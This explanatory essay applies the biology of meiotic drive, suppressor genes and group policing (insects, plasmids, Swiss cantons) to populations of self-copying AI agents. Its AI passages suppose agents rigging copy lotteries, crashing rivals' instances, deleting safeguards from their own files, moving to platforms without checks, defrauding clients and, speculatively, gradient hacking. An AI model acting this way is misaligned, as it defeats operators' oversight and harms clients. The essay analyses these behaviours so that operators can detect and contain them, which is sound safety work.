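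Nobody knows the true number, because drive is easy to overlook. In *Drosophila* flies, biologists have identified more than 20 drivers on sex chromosomes and only one on the other chromosomes. The difference is partly biological, but it also exists because a brood with almost no sons is easy to notice. A driver on another chromosome may go unnoticed unless it is near a gene with a visible effect, as SD was in Hiraizumi's flies. Weak or suppressed drivers are also hard to detect.

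A driver that has taken over a population cannot be detected within it, because every animal has two copies and all offspring inherit the driver as they would any gene that every animal shares. Researchers have found such drivers by crossing the animals with others from a population without the driver. The known cases therefore probably include too many drivers that stopped partway and too few that took over quickly.

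The same problem could arise with AI agents. If every agent on a platform used the same trick to get extra copies, comparing the agents with each other would not reveal it. To detect it, an operator would have to test them alongside agents started from the original files.

### Where the analogy with copied agents holds

An agent that copies itself whole has nothing like rival gene copies inside it. It passes all of its files to every child, so no file can gain at the expense of another.

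A composite agent that passes on only some of its parts is a closer match to meiotic drive. Suppose each agent keeps 100 notes but has room to give its child only 50. A note that begins "critical, always keep" might be passed on far more than half of the time, and would outlast most of the other notes in its lineage. But it would still be confined to that lineage. If the note made agents produce fewer copies, the whole lineage would shrink relative to lineages without it. Genes aren't limited in this way, because sexual reproduction keeps moving them into new families.

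A part of an agent can therefore spread like a driver only if parts from different lineages mix. Suppose an operator makes each new agent by merging the prompts of two successful ones, and has a language model choose between conflicting instructions. A fair choice would keep each parent's version half of the time, but an instruction that includes the words "essential, do not remove" might survive 75% of the time. The pair of parents now corresponds to the animal and their two prompts to its two gene copies, so the equations apply unchanged. The instruction would spread as long as it reduced a pair's number of children by less than a third. It would stop spreading before every agent had it if it were harmless when one parent carried it but very harmful when both did, perhaps because two long, protected passages left no room for anything useful.

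The 75% figure is an illustration, but an operator could measure the real one by merging many pairs of prompts that differ in one instruction and counting how often each version survives. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the model that rewrote prompts may also have favoured careful wording. This would not be meiotic drive, because each prompt had only one parent, so there was no rival version to displace.

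Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, shows that part of an AI system can be rated highly without doing useful work. The program invented new rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule got a very high rating by listing itself among the discoverers of other valuable rules. Eurisko did not copy rules in proportion to their ratings, but if it had, this one would have spread.

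Whole agents can also behave like drivers if several lineages share one copying budget. Copying only whole teams has the same effect as fair meiosis. Suppose an operator does this with teams of four and then shuffles the new agents into new teams. An agent that gets itself onto the copying list twice, in place of a teammate, receives half of the new places instead of a quarter. With $n$ agents in a team, such a variant spreads when rare if

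$$nk(1-t) > 1$$

where $k$ is its share of the team's new copies and $t$ is the fraction of those copies that its cheating costs the team. Here $n$ is 4 and $k$ is 0.5, so the variant spreads unless it costs the team at least half of its copies. This is grabbing from a common pool again, except that the pool consists of copies instead of money. An animal with one driver and one ordinary gene copy is like a team of two unrelated members.

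The comparison with genes understates the danger in larger teams. A gene's fair share is one half, and it can at most double that, so no driver can spread if it reduces its carriers' offspring by more than half. One agent in a team of ten could take up to ten times its fair share. If all the copies made were its own, it would spread even if it destroyed nearly 90% of the copies the team would otherwise have made.

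To detect this kind of cheating, an operator would have to compare the number of copies each lineage has with the number it was entitled to, much as Hiraizumi noticed SD by counting red-eyed and white-eyed flies. Inspecting agents' work would not reveal it, because a driver may do its job as well as any other agent. Removing the cheat should be easier than it was for the mouse breeders, who needed five generations, because an operator who knows which instruction to look for can search every agent's files and delete it the same day.

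A more speculative comparison is with gradient hacking. An algorithm called gradient descent trains an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. In gradient hacking, which is hypothetical, part of the model would influence these adjustments so that they left that part intact. Such a part would resemble a driver because it would persist without making the model better at its task. But training usually adjusts a single set of weights, so no rival versions compete for places in the next generation, and there is no equivalent of the mixing that carries a driver into new families. It is unclear what $k$ and $t$ would measure in that setting, so the invasion condition can't predict whether gradient hacking will occur.

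## How suppressors of cheating genes spread

Drivers are widespread, yet most genes still reach half of a carrier's offspring. One likely reason is that suppressors stop drivers from exceeding that share. Even if a suppressor benefits the population, it has to leave more copies of itself than the genes it competes with to become common, just as a driver does.

### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, Egbert Leigh explained why this should usually happen. A driver reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. This harms nearly all of the carriers' other genes, because they don't get a larger share of the offspring that remain. There are thousands of these other genes, so sooner or later a mutation in one of them will disable the driver. The mutation then spreads because its carriers no longer lose offspring to the driver. Leigh called the genome a parliament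 and later wrote, in a passage that Veller quotes, that "the overwhelming majority" of its genes will combine against one that profits at the expense of the whole.

The metaphor is slightly misleading, because genes don't vote and one suppressor can be enough. The majority's size matters because each gene is another place where a suppressor can arise. The biologists Thomas Scott and Stuart West work out how much it matters in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They imagine new cheating genes appearing from time to time, each followed after a delay by its suppressor. Let $\theta$ be the share of genes that would gain from a particular kind of cheating. If cheats and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over the long run is roughly

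$$\text{strength of the cheat} \times \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

If half of the genes gain, the distortion is at full strength on average. If 4% gain, it averages about 4% of full strength. Scott and West estimate that about 4% of a woman's genes would gain from a bias towards daughters, and about 0.1% of a fruit fly's genes from a bias towards sons. The total number of genes and the mutation rate cancel out, because raising either one speeds up cheats and suppressors equally. (The formula becomes unreliable when $\theta$ is large, since several cheats may then be spreading at once.)

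### When suppression is worth its cost

A suppressor may use energy or interfere with other genes, so it can also reduce its carrier's number of offspring. Scott and West compare this loss with the loss the suppressor prevents. In their model, a cheating gene increases its own transmission by changing a trait of its carrier, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, and this change reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction $t$. The suppressor is on another chromosome and is active only in animals that carry the cheating gene. It stops the cheating completely but reduces those animals' number of offspring by a fraction $c$.

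Suppose that every animal already has the cheating gene. Most of them lose $t$, but an animal with the suppressor loses only $c$, so compared with the others it leaves

$$\frac{1-c}{1-t}$$

times as many offspring. The suppressor spreads if $c < t$. With a cost of 5%, it multiplies by 1.36 per generation relative to its rivals if the cheat costs 30%, by 1.06 if the cheat costs 10%, and not at all if the cheat costs 4%. Stronger cheating therefore makes suppression both more likely and, in most cases, faster.

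In one of their examples, suppression costs 10% and the harm rises in proportion to the bias:

| Offspring that inherit the cheat | Carriers' loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | Cheat takes over and stays |
| 59% | 9% | Cheat takes over and stays |
| 65% | 15% | Suppressor spreads and the cheat disappears |
| 80% | 30% | Suppressor spreads and the cheat disappears |

Weak cheating genes persist because suppressing them would do more harm than they do. In this model, the lasting damage from a cheating gene can't exceed the harm done by suppressing it, so the damage must be small if suppression does little harm.

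Cheats may not stay weak, however. Without a suppressor, a version that reaches 59% of offspring displaces one that reaches 55%, because the larger share outweighs the extra harm. Successive versions get stronger until the harm from any further bias would outweigh the gain, which in this example doesn't happen until the cheat reaches all offspring. The cheat passes 60% long before then, so the suppressor spreads and the cheat disappears. A cheat would last indefinitely only if it stopped getting stronger while it still did less harm than suppression.

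Scott and West found the same pattern in models of three biological cases: an X chromosome that biases the sex ratio, a gene that makes its carrier help others only if the carrier inherited it from its mother, and a plasmid that makes its bacterial host produce something that benefits the whole group. A plasmid is a piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to their neighbours, so neighbours are more likely to share it than to share their other genes. Helping neighbours can therefore benefit the plasmid while harming the bacterium's other genes. The plasmid's "cheating" is extra cooperation, and suppressing it makes the bacterium more selfish. A parliament of genes protects the reproduction of the individual that contains it, whether or not that benefits others.

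Whether a suppressor spreads also depends on how common the cheat is. A suppressor that is always active harms every carrier but helps only those that also have the cheat. It spreads only if the share of animals with the cheat is greater than roughly $c/t$, where $c$ is the fitness lost to the suppressor and $t$ is the fitness lost to the cheat. If the suppressor lowers fitness by 1% and the cheat lowers it by 20%, more than 5% of animals must have the cheat. Below that level the suppressor declines, even though it would be useful if the cheat became common again.

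The two kinds of suppressor also differ in whether the cheating gene survives. An on-demand suppressor reduces an animal's fitness only if the animal carries the cheating gene, so the gene becomes a disadvantage and disappears. A suppressor that is always active reduces fitness equally with or without the gene. It spreads to the whole population and leaves the gene harmless but still present. Crosses between fly species have separated such genes from their suppressors, producing broods with skewed sex ratios even though the parent species showed no skew.

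Other evidence also fits the model. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger sex-ratio distortion have stronger suppression. In experiments on two fly species, populations with an X-chromosome driver evolved suppressors. A suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in about five generations.

### Suppressors near the driver and far from it

Scott and West leave out drivers such as Segregation Distorter, which gain by disabling rival sperm rather than by changing a trait. Many of these drivers mainly harm animals that inherit them from both parents. Stopping drive in an animal with one copy may therefore not benefit that animal, so the suppressor has to gain less directly, in a way that Veller modelled.

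As before, let $k$ be the share of offspring that inherit the driver from a parent with one copy, and $s$ the fraction of offspring lost by an animal with two copies. Animals with one copy lose none. The driver then settles at a share $p = (2k-1)/s$ of all copies of the gene, if this is less than 1.

Now suppose a suppressor appears on a different chromosome. It makes meiosis fair in its carrier, so the offspring that inherit the suppressor are less likely to inherit the driver too. They are therefore less likely to have two copies of the driver, and they leave more offspring on average. The suppressor's advantage per generation is about

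$$2p^2(1-p)(2k-1)s$$

This advantage is zero if the driver is absent. It is also zero if the driver has taken over, because no animal then has a rival copy to protect. A suppressor that arrives after the takeover cannot undo the damage, but in Scott and West's model it still can, because the cheat keeps distorting a trait. For a given $k$ and $s$, the advantage would be greatest when the driver makes up two thirds of all copies.

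The fate of a suppressor that arises right beside the driver's place on the chromosome depends on which version of the gene is there. If it is the driver, the suppressor disables a gene it will almost always be inherited with, so it suffers the driver's harm without the extra transmission and is almost certain to die out. If it is the ordinary copy, the suppressor stays with the harmless version, which gives it an advantage of about $p^2s$.

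Suppose the driver reaches 55% of offspring and animals with two copies have 20% lower fitness, so $p$ is one half. A suppressor beside the ordinary copy then has an advantage of about 5% per generation, compared with 0.5% for one on another chromosome. Most new mutations disappear by chance while they are rare. A suppressor that arises at the driver's location has about a 5% chance of surviving this stage, even after including those that arise beside the driver instead of the ordinary copy. A suppressor elsewhere has about a 1% chance.

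Distant genes can still be the likelier source, because there are more of them. If paired chromosomes exchanged no DNA and all had the same length, most suppressors would come from other chromosomes once the number of chromosomes exceeded

$$1 + \frac{1}{2(2k-1)}$$

This is six for the driver in the example and two for a driver that reaches 75% of offspring. Veller concludes that the parliament usually suppresses strong drivers, while weak ones may be left for their neighbours, which Veller calls the party, to suppress. A driver in the middle of a chromosome is also suppressed sooner than one near the tip, because it has close neighbours on both sides.

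Even a small reduction in offspring can prevent a suppressor from spreading at most locations in the genome. In the example, a suppressor that reduced its carrier's offspring by 1% could spread if it were beside the ordinary copy, but not if it were on another chromosome, where its advantage is only 0.5%. The genes in Leigh's majority may therefore benefit from stopping a driver that is too weak for any effective suppressor among them to spread.

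Selection on distant genes does not always favour fairness either. *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* reports a mathematical result that distant genes which push inheritance back towards Mendel's ratio always increase. But *On the evolutionary stability of Mendelian segregation* (Ubeda and Haig, 2005) found an exception for genes that act differently in the two sexes. Suppose animals with two different versions of a gene do best. If a distant gene makes 75% of these animals' eggs carry one version and 75% of their sperm carry the other, then 62.5% of their offspring have both versions, instead of 50%. By making meiosis unfair, the distant gene ends up in fitter offspring.

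### Drivers that have escaped suppression

Suppression can work quickly. In about two decades, a driver called Paris spread through *Drosophila simulans* populations from southeast Africa to Egypt, leaving them with far too many females. According to Price and colleagues, suppressors followed only a few years later and restored normal sex ratios.

SR, the X-chromosome driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, is more than a million years old, and nobody has found a suppressor for it. Nor has anyone found one that stops the mouse t haplotype from driving. Price and colleagues consider five explanations for SR:

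- Researchers may have missed the suppressors. This is unlikely, because large studies from the 1940s to the 2010s looked in the populations where suppressors should be.
- The driver may do too little harm to matter. But carrier males have no fertile sons, and in one experiment females with two copies had fewer than half as many offspring as other females.
- The species may be bad at evolving suppressors. However, an isolated subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver.
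- The right mutation may not have happened yet. That would be surprising in an abundant fly that has had a million years.
- SR may have become almost impossible to suppress.

The last explanation seems the most promising. SR sits in a block of more than 2,100 genes that flies inherit together, so mutations that strengthen the driver or get around suppressors can build up beside it. After many rounds of this, an effective suppressor might have to do several things at once, which would be hard for one mutation to do. But Price and colleagues point out that once the old suppressors had disappeared, the defences against them would have no use, and it is unclear why those defences would not decay.

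A better explanation for why SR has not taken over is sperm competition, which may also hold back the t haplotype. SR is rare in the northern United States, where females mate with more males, and females in laboratory populations with SR evolved to mate more often. Multiple mating doesn't stop SR from killing sperm, but it reduces what SR gains. Modelling suggests that multiple mating can hold SR steady only in combination with the losses of females with two copies.

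Leigh's argument therefore describes a tendency, whose strength is hard to estimate because the known drivers are not a representative sample. If the arms-race explanation is right, it is a bad sign when a cheat has survived many attempted fixes, because each fix will have favoured versions of the cheat that get around it.

### Allotting copies by lottery

Suppressors act against particular drivers, but meiosis protects more generally by giving each gene copy an even chance of being passed on. Frank credits Leigh with seeing that this even chance gives genes a common interest in their carrier's success. Kuemmerli et al (2010) apply the idea to groups of any kind and suggest it may also help explain cooperation in human societies that impose monogamy.

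*Social Justice, Genomic Justice and the Veil of Ignorance* (Okasha, 2012) compares fair meiosis to a thought experiment about justice by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one they chose, and argued that this person would choose the society with the highest average well-being. Similarly, under fair meiosis a gene has the same chance as its rival of reaching each offspring, so its prospects depend on its carrier's success.

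An operator could run a similar lottery among AI agents. Suppose four agents share an account, and whenever the account can pay for a new instance, the platform picks one of them at random to copy. If the team earns eight copies, each agent gets two on average. An agent that takes credit for a teammate's work still gets two on average, while one that helps the team earn twelve copies gets three.

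This has almost the same effect as copying whole teams, and the team doesn't have to save up for four copies at a time. But it adds luck, since each agent has a 32% chance of having no copies after four independent draws. The operator can avoid this by leaving past winners out of the draw until every member has won once.

The lottery removes competition only among the agents in the draw. If the operator drew from the whole platform regardless of earnings, defectors would have no advantage, but neither would good workers. Drawing within teams still rewards good work, but it also rewards teams for defrauding clients.

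The draw also has to be beyond the participants' influence, and genes get around that in several ways. *Games in Tetrads* (Haig, 2010) describes how some exploit the order in which meiosis separates chromosomes. Segregation Distorter acts after the draw, disabling the sperm that received the other copy. An AI agent could similarly crash a teammate's new instance as it starts up. It could also enter the draw under two names or, if it can predict the random numbers, time the team's purchases so that it wins.

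An operator would therefore have to keep the list of members, the source of random numbers and the process that starts new instances out of the agents' reach. A lottery makes interference easier to detect, because the operator knows how often each member should win. In a fair lottery among four members, each should win about 25 of 100 independent draws, and the chance that a particular agent wins 40 or more is less than one in a thousand.

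Uncertainty can also restrain favouritism in other ways. *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* mentions insect workers that help raise other workers' offspring when uncertain how closely related they are, but kill those offspring when they can tell workers' eggs from the queen's. Similarly, an agent that can't tell which teammates are its copies can't favour them. But copies would be hard to disguise if they write or behave in recognisable ways.

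### What could act as a parliament among AI agents

Leigh's argument would apply to AI agents only if an agent had many parts that it didn't always pass on together, the cheat harmed most of those parts, and changes in those parts could stop the cheat.

Agents that copy themselves whole don't meet these conditions. Suppose an agent has a note that gets it copied twice when its teammates are copied once. Its prompt, memory and code are also copied twice, so they gain as much as the note does. If a change to the prompt made the agent stop cheating, the new prompt would be copied less often than the old one. In Veller's model, a suppressor that arises right next to the driver is almost certain to die out, and every suppressor in a clone is in that position.

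A safeguard that an operator adds to the agents' files has the same problem. Any descendant that loses the safeguard can cheat again and will multiply faster than its relatives. The safeguard is more likely to last if it is part of the platform, where agents can't edit it.

Something closer to a parliament of genes could arise among agents whose prompts an operator merges. The driver in that example was an instruction marked "essential, do not remove". A second instruction might tell the model doing the merging to ignore such labels, and children that inherited it would be less likely to inherit the driver. If the driver does harm when both parents have it, those children would earn more on average and their prompts would be merged more often. The suppressor could therefore spread even if the operator noticed nothing.

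A suppressor might also take a long time to appear, because a prompt has perhaps 50 instructions, while an animal has thousands of genes. In a population as small as 100 agents, luck would matter much more than an advantage of 0.5% per round. And an agent that can edit its own prompt might delete the suppressor, whereas a driver can't remove suppressor genes from its carrier's genome.

The companies that supply an agent's parts could also suppress cheating. Suppose one company rents its model to 1,000 agents from 50 lineages. It gains nothing when one lineage takes copies from another, but it loses money if the cheating reduces the platform's total business. It is like a gene on a different chromosome from the driver, and it can act by refusing service. But there are only a few such companies, and a cheating lineage could switch to a less strict one. Rival agents also have a reason to act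 against a cheat that harms them, but that is policing by other individuals rather than suppression by the cheat's own parts.

Even if an agent's parts suppressed cheaters among themselves, this would not protect clients. An agent that collects advances and never does the work can afford more copies of itself, and all of its parts spread with those copies. The company that supplies its model also earns more rent, at least until clients leave. None of the parts gains from stopping the fraud, just as a fox's genes gain nothing from making it spare rabbits.

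## Mutual policing and its costs

An agent that finds a teammate overdrawing their shared account could use some of its own computing to check every withdrawal and cancel the unjustified ones. This is an example of policing, which is anything group members do, at some loss to themselves, that reduces what others gain by defecting. Only the agent that checks gives up computing, but the whole team benefits, including members that never check. Policing can therefore become common only if enough of the benefit goes to the agents that police or to their copies.

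### Frank's model of policing

When four unrelated agents grab from a common pool and nobody stops them, they end up spending 75% of their effort on grabbing. In 1995 Frank gave the members of such a group a second trait, the amount they invest in policing one another. As before, let $x$ be an agent's own grabbing and $y$ its team's average. Let $a$ be the agent's own policing, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\bar a$ the team's average policing, and $c$ the cost of policing at full strength. In the form that Brandvain and Wade give, the agent's fitness is

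$$w = \left[\bar a - ca + (1-\bar a)\,\frac{x}{y}\right]\bigl[1-(1-\bar a)\,y\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the agent's share of the team's output. Members divide a fraction $\bar a$ of the output equally and compete for the rest, and the agent gives up $ca$ to do its policing. The second bracket is the team's output per member. Policing cancels a fraction $\bar a$ of all grabbing, so only the remaining grabbing lowers output. If nobody polices, the formula reduces to the earlier one, and grabbing settles at $1-r$, where $r$ is relatedness.

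Suppose a variant then appears that polices a little. Its members have an income of $r$, so each unit of policing costs them $cr$. It raises the team's average policing by $r$ units, and each of those units raises output by the amount of grabbing it cancels, which is $1-r$. Policing spreads if $r(1-r)$ is greater than $cr$, or

$$r < 1 - c$$

With a cost of 0.3, policing spreads if relatedness is below 0.7. The table shows what happens when a variant starts to police at 10% of full strength in two kinds of team:

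| | Four unrelated agents | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Grabbing without policing | 75% | 20% |
| Fitness without policing | 0.250 | 0.800 |
| Team's average policing | 2.5% | 8% |
| Fitness of the policing variant | 0.261 | 0.792 |

Policing spreads among strangers even though they get back little of what they do for the team. Grabbing has left them with so little income that giving up 3% of it is a small loss, and there is a lot of grabbing to prevent. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so they lose more by policing than they gain.

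In this version of the model, if selection favors any policing, policing increases until it cancels all grabbing. Every agent then has a fitness of $1-c$, compared with $r$ in an unpoliced team. Policing evolves when $r < 1-c$, which is exactly when it leaves everyone better off.

This result holds only if policing costs a fixed proportion of an agent's income. If it costs a fixed amount $k$ instead, the condition becomes $r(1-r) > k$, and very low relatedness also prevents policing. With $k = 0.1$, teams of nine or more strangers are too poor to start policing. An agent that pays the same price for each check, whatever it earns, is closer to this case.

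When policing cancels most grabbing, it also selects for agents that try harder to grab, because they must do so to gain anything. With four strangers and a cost of 0.3, attempted grabbing rises from 0.75 towards 4.3 as policing becomes complete. A level above 1 would wipe out the team's entire output if policing stopped. Frank compares such agents to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings it to the surface. If grabbing uses up resources, strong policing can instead make agents less competitive, because most of the effort is wasted. But investment in policing then falls too, since there is less to prevent.

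### Selection within and among groups

Brandvain and Wade showed in 2007 that relatedness works against policing, as Frank's condition suggests, but only indirectly. They added policing to their genetic model of competing siblings and separated selection within families from selection among them. Within a family, selection always opposed policing that lowered the fitness of the members doing it, because members that didn't police got the same benefits without that loss. Selection among families could favour such policing, and for a given amount of competition this selection was about twice as strong when families consisted of full siblings instead of half-siblings.

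If grabbing stays at 60% in both kinds of family, policing can spread at any cost below 0.75 among full siblings, but only below 0.375 among half-siblings. When grabbing also evolves, it settles at 50% among full siblings and 75% among half-siblings, and the cost limits become 0.5 and 0.75. The less related families can then support policing at a higher cost. High relatedness helps policing spread, but it also removes most of the grabbing that makes policing worthwhile. An operator who mixes unrelated agents, hoping they will police each other, would therefore get grabbing before policing.

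The genetic model also gives reason to doubt that groups often reach the endpoint Frank calculated. Some populations settled into a stable mixture of police and "civilians". Mutations could shift them towards complete policing, but only if the right changes to both traits arose in the right order. Brandvain and Wade estimate that this takes around 1/(mutation rate)² generations, or a million generations at a mutation rate of one in 1,000. The delay might matter less for agents, because their files change more often than genes do. Extreme competitors in the model were as likely as anyone else to be police, so policing others is no evidence that an agent restrains itself.

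### The second-order free rider

In the example with four strangers, the agent that polices has a fitness of 0.261, but its three teammates have 0.269 because they get the same increase in output without doing any policing. So even if policing solves the problem of defectors, it seems to create a new free-rider problem. A variant that cooperates but leaves policing to others has the same advantage as the three teammates, and theorists call it a second-order free rider.

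Policing spreads in the model anyway because most agents belong to teams without police, where fitness is only 0.250. The policing agent does worse than its teammates but better than the average agent. Policing spreads only if many teams compete for the same places. If the whole population were one team, a policing agent would always have below-average fitness, and policing would disappear.

Competition between teams can also keep policing in place once it is common. Suppose every agent polices fully and has a fitness of 0.7, and then one member of a team of four cuts its policing to 90%. If the team is holding back a grabbing level of 4.3, enough grabbing gets through to lower that member's fitness to 0.652. If the team is holding back a level of only 0.75, the member's fitness rises to 0.716, and agents that police less spread. Such agents therefore do best when grabbing has been low for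 some time.

Frank applied the same reasoning to ostracism, where the benefit comes later. In the first of two periods, members act selfishly or cooperate, and cooperators can pay to expel selfish members. Those who remain then share a more cooperative group. Let $d$ be the fraction of fitness that cooperating costs, $K$ the weight of the second period relative to the first, and $c$ the cost of policing. Ostracism starts to spread if

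$$c < \frac{K(d-r)}{1-d}$$

If cooperating costs 30% and the second period counts double, ten strangers can support a cost of up to 0.57 and five strangers up to 0.29. At a relatedness of 0.3 or more, ostracism never starts. In this model, each member's policing burden is proportional to the number of selfish members, so free riders gain almost nothing by skipping it when defectors are rare. This answer to free riding is less useful where police have to search for defectors, because searching takes the same effort whether or not they find any.

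Cheaper policing also reduces what a free rider saves. A given amount of policing costs a well-resourced member a smaller fraction of its fitness, and Frank (1996) found that small differences in resources shift the policing to stronger members while weaker ones stop. This fits the observation in *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* that dominant or specialised individuals often do the policing in animal groups. (It also gives a few members power that they could abuse.)

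Free riding isn't a problem if those who police others gain directly from doing so. Soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to supply them with nitrogen, and so avoid wasting those resources. An AI agent that refuses to hire a supplier that cheated it benefits in much the same way. Its refusal also protects other customers, but it would refuse even if there were none.

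### Egg-eating in insect colonies

The best evidence that policing works comes from ants, bees and wasps. In many species, workers cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. On a scale where a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, it is 0.25 to the queen's sons and about 0.15 to another worker's sons. She therefore gains by laying her own eggs, but also by eating other workers' eggs if the queen's eggs replace them.

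Honeybee workers police each other's egg-laying on a large scale. They lay about 7% of male eggs but produce only 0.1% of adult males, which implies that other bees remove about 99% of their eggs (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks 2004, *When Resistance Is Useless*). *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers) reports that at most 0.1% of workers lay eggs in colonies with a queen. Theory predicts that 54% would lay without policing. When a colony loses its queen, the workers stop policing, and about 40% of them lay eggs.

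Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They defined the effectiveness of policing as the extra chance that nestmates kill an egg if a worker laid it instead of the queen. To estimate it, they used trials that tracked both kinds of egg, or compared workers' share of male eggs with their share of adult males. They also used dissections to find out how many workers had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the pattern:

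| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers, with queen | Laying workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| *Vespula germanica* | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

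Across all ten species, the correlation between the effectiveness of policing and the share of workers that laid eggs was −0.94, and the relationship held after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry among the species. In colonies with a queen, workers were more likely to lay in species where they were more closely related to each other, because those species policed less effectively. In colonies without a queen, more closely related workers were less likely to lay, as Hamilton's rule predicts when only relatedness restrains them. The comparison is imperfect because a colony without a queen is also about to die out, so it has less future output to protect.

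Policing reduces egg-laying so much partly because it removes the incentive. Wenseleers and colleagues call this acquiescence, and calculated when it should be complete. Let $n$ be the number of workers, $q$ the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one a laying worker lays, $R$ the relatedness between sisters, and $S$ the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's. A worker that starts laying replaces a fraction $S/q$ of the queen's sons with her own, but stops working and so costs the colony $1/n$ of its output. No worker gains by laying if

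$$S < \frac{q}{n}\,(1+4R)$$

In a hive of 35,000 bees, this requires policing to be more than 99.8% effective, while 97.7% is enough in a hornet colony of 400. Larger colonies need stricter policing because losing one worker's labour affects them less. Larger teams of AI agents should also need stricter policing, if an agent that cheats spends less time on useful work.

Biologists agree less about why workers police. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) contrasts the relatedness explanation with an efficiency explanation, in which workers police because egg-laying by workers reduces the colony's output. It compared 50 species and found no effect of relatedness on who produced the males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a later comparison of 90 species, in which workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more related to the queen's sons, and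 14% where they were more related to other workers' sons. But workers in some species police even though their queens mate only once, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation.

Some insects also evade policing. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees don't remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped. An AI agent that moved its business to a platform without checks would be evading policing in a similar way to these Asian honeybees.

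### Police budgets in Switzerland

*A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) looked for the same relationships in the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces under a single criminal code. Kümmerli measured defection by registered crimes per person and policing by public spending on it per person. In place of relatedness, he used an index of similarity that was higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller proportion of foreigners.

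As the theory predicts, cantons with higher similarity had less crime once Kümmerli controlled for police spending (a correlation of −0.81 in 2009), and they spent less on police (−0.54). Cantons that spent more had more crime (0.70), probably because crime leads governments to hire police. Kümmerli therefore compared changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people in the 16 cantons that increased spending, and rose by 1.8 per 1,000 in the six that cut it.

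This is weak support for the evolutionary theory. The city canton of Basel-Stadt had 109 crimes per 1,000 people and spent about 770 francs per person on police, while rural Appenzell Innerrhoden had 27 crimes and spent about 240 francs. The similarity index separates these two cantons, but so would almost any measure of how urban they are. The comparison over time is more convincing, though it covers only 22 cantons and one two-year interval. It supports only the claim that policing reduces crime, which economists had already found by other methods.

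The Swiss case does show another way to deal with second-order free riders. Citizens pay for the police through taxes, so nobody can save money by leaving policing to others. A platform could similarly fund audits with a fee on every agent's earnings.

### Obedience in plasmids

Eating a worker bee's egg works as policing whether or not that worker accepts the rule, but other forms of policing work only if their targets respond. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) models such a case in plasmids that copy themselves inside a bacterium and reach new cells only when it divides. The plasmids carry genes that help their host, but each copy also uses some of the host's resources. A plasmid that copies itself faster outnumbers the others in its cell but slows the growth of the cell they all depend on.

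Many plasmids limit their numbers with an inhibitor, a molecule that slows copying. Each plasmid releases some into the cell, so the more plasmids there are, the more slowly they all copy themselves. The model gives each plasmid three traits that can mutate separately:

- its copying rate when there is no inhibitor
- how much inhibitor it makes, which is its policing
- how strongly the inhibitor slows its own copying, which is its obedience

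When policing and obedience are separate traits, a new kind of cheating is possible. A plasmid that makes plenty of inhibitor but barely responds to it holds back its rivals while it multiplies. Selection within a cell favours such plasmids, but selection among cells works against them.

Kentzoglanakis and colleagues ran 50 simulations, starting with plasmids that neither made the inhibitor nor responded to it. On average, both traits evolved, and plasmid numbers came under control. Without the inhibitor, cells grew fastest at a copying rate just below the point where plasmids multiplied until they killed the cell. With the inhibitor, the best rate was further from that point. When the researchers mixed plasmids that had this control with others that lacked it, the uncontrolled type quickly disappeared, even if both types started in the same cells.

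Obedience survived because a plasmid could not leave a cell it had damaged. Plasmids in the same cell were nearly identical, and they differed about ten times more between cells than within them, so cells with disobedient plasmids were outcompeted as a whole. When making the inhibitor burdened the cell, the plasmids made less of it, but they became slightly more obedient and copied themselves more slowly to begin with. Control still worked, though less well, and more cells lost their plasmids.

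Teams of AI agents could easily have a system like this. Suppose any agent can post a warning that the shared budget is running low, and agents are supposed to spend less when warned. An agent that posted many warnings but kept spending would get more of the budget than the others. A platform can enforce a spending limit itself so that it doesn't have to rely on agents obeying the warnings.

### What copied agents would need

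Kentzoglanakis and colleagues list three conditions that help competition between groups outweigh the advantage of cheats and free riders within them: individuals seldom move between groups, each new group comes from only a few old ones, and there are more groups than members in each. An operator who runs 1,000 separate teams of four, and starts each new team from one successful old team, would meet all three. A single marketplace with 4,000 agents would not, because there would be no rival marketplace to gain if the agents neglected policing. Agents that can rent their own servers and change platforms also fail the first condition, since they can leave before their team suffers for what they did.

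Policing also has to take little effort compared with the damage it prevents. Rerunning a software test takes an agent very little effort, but finding out whether a teammate did a thorough security review may take nearly as much as doing the review again. Even when policing is easy, agents will police only what harms them, so it won't protect clients from a team that profits by overcharging them.

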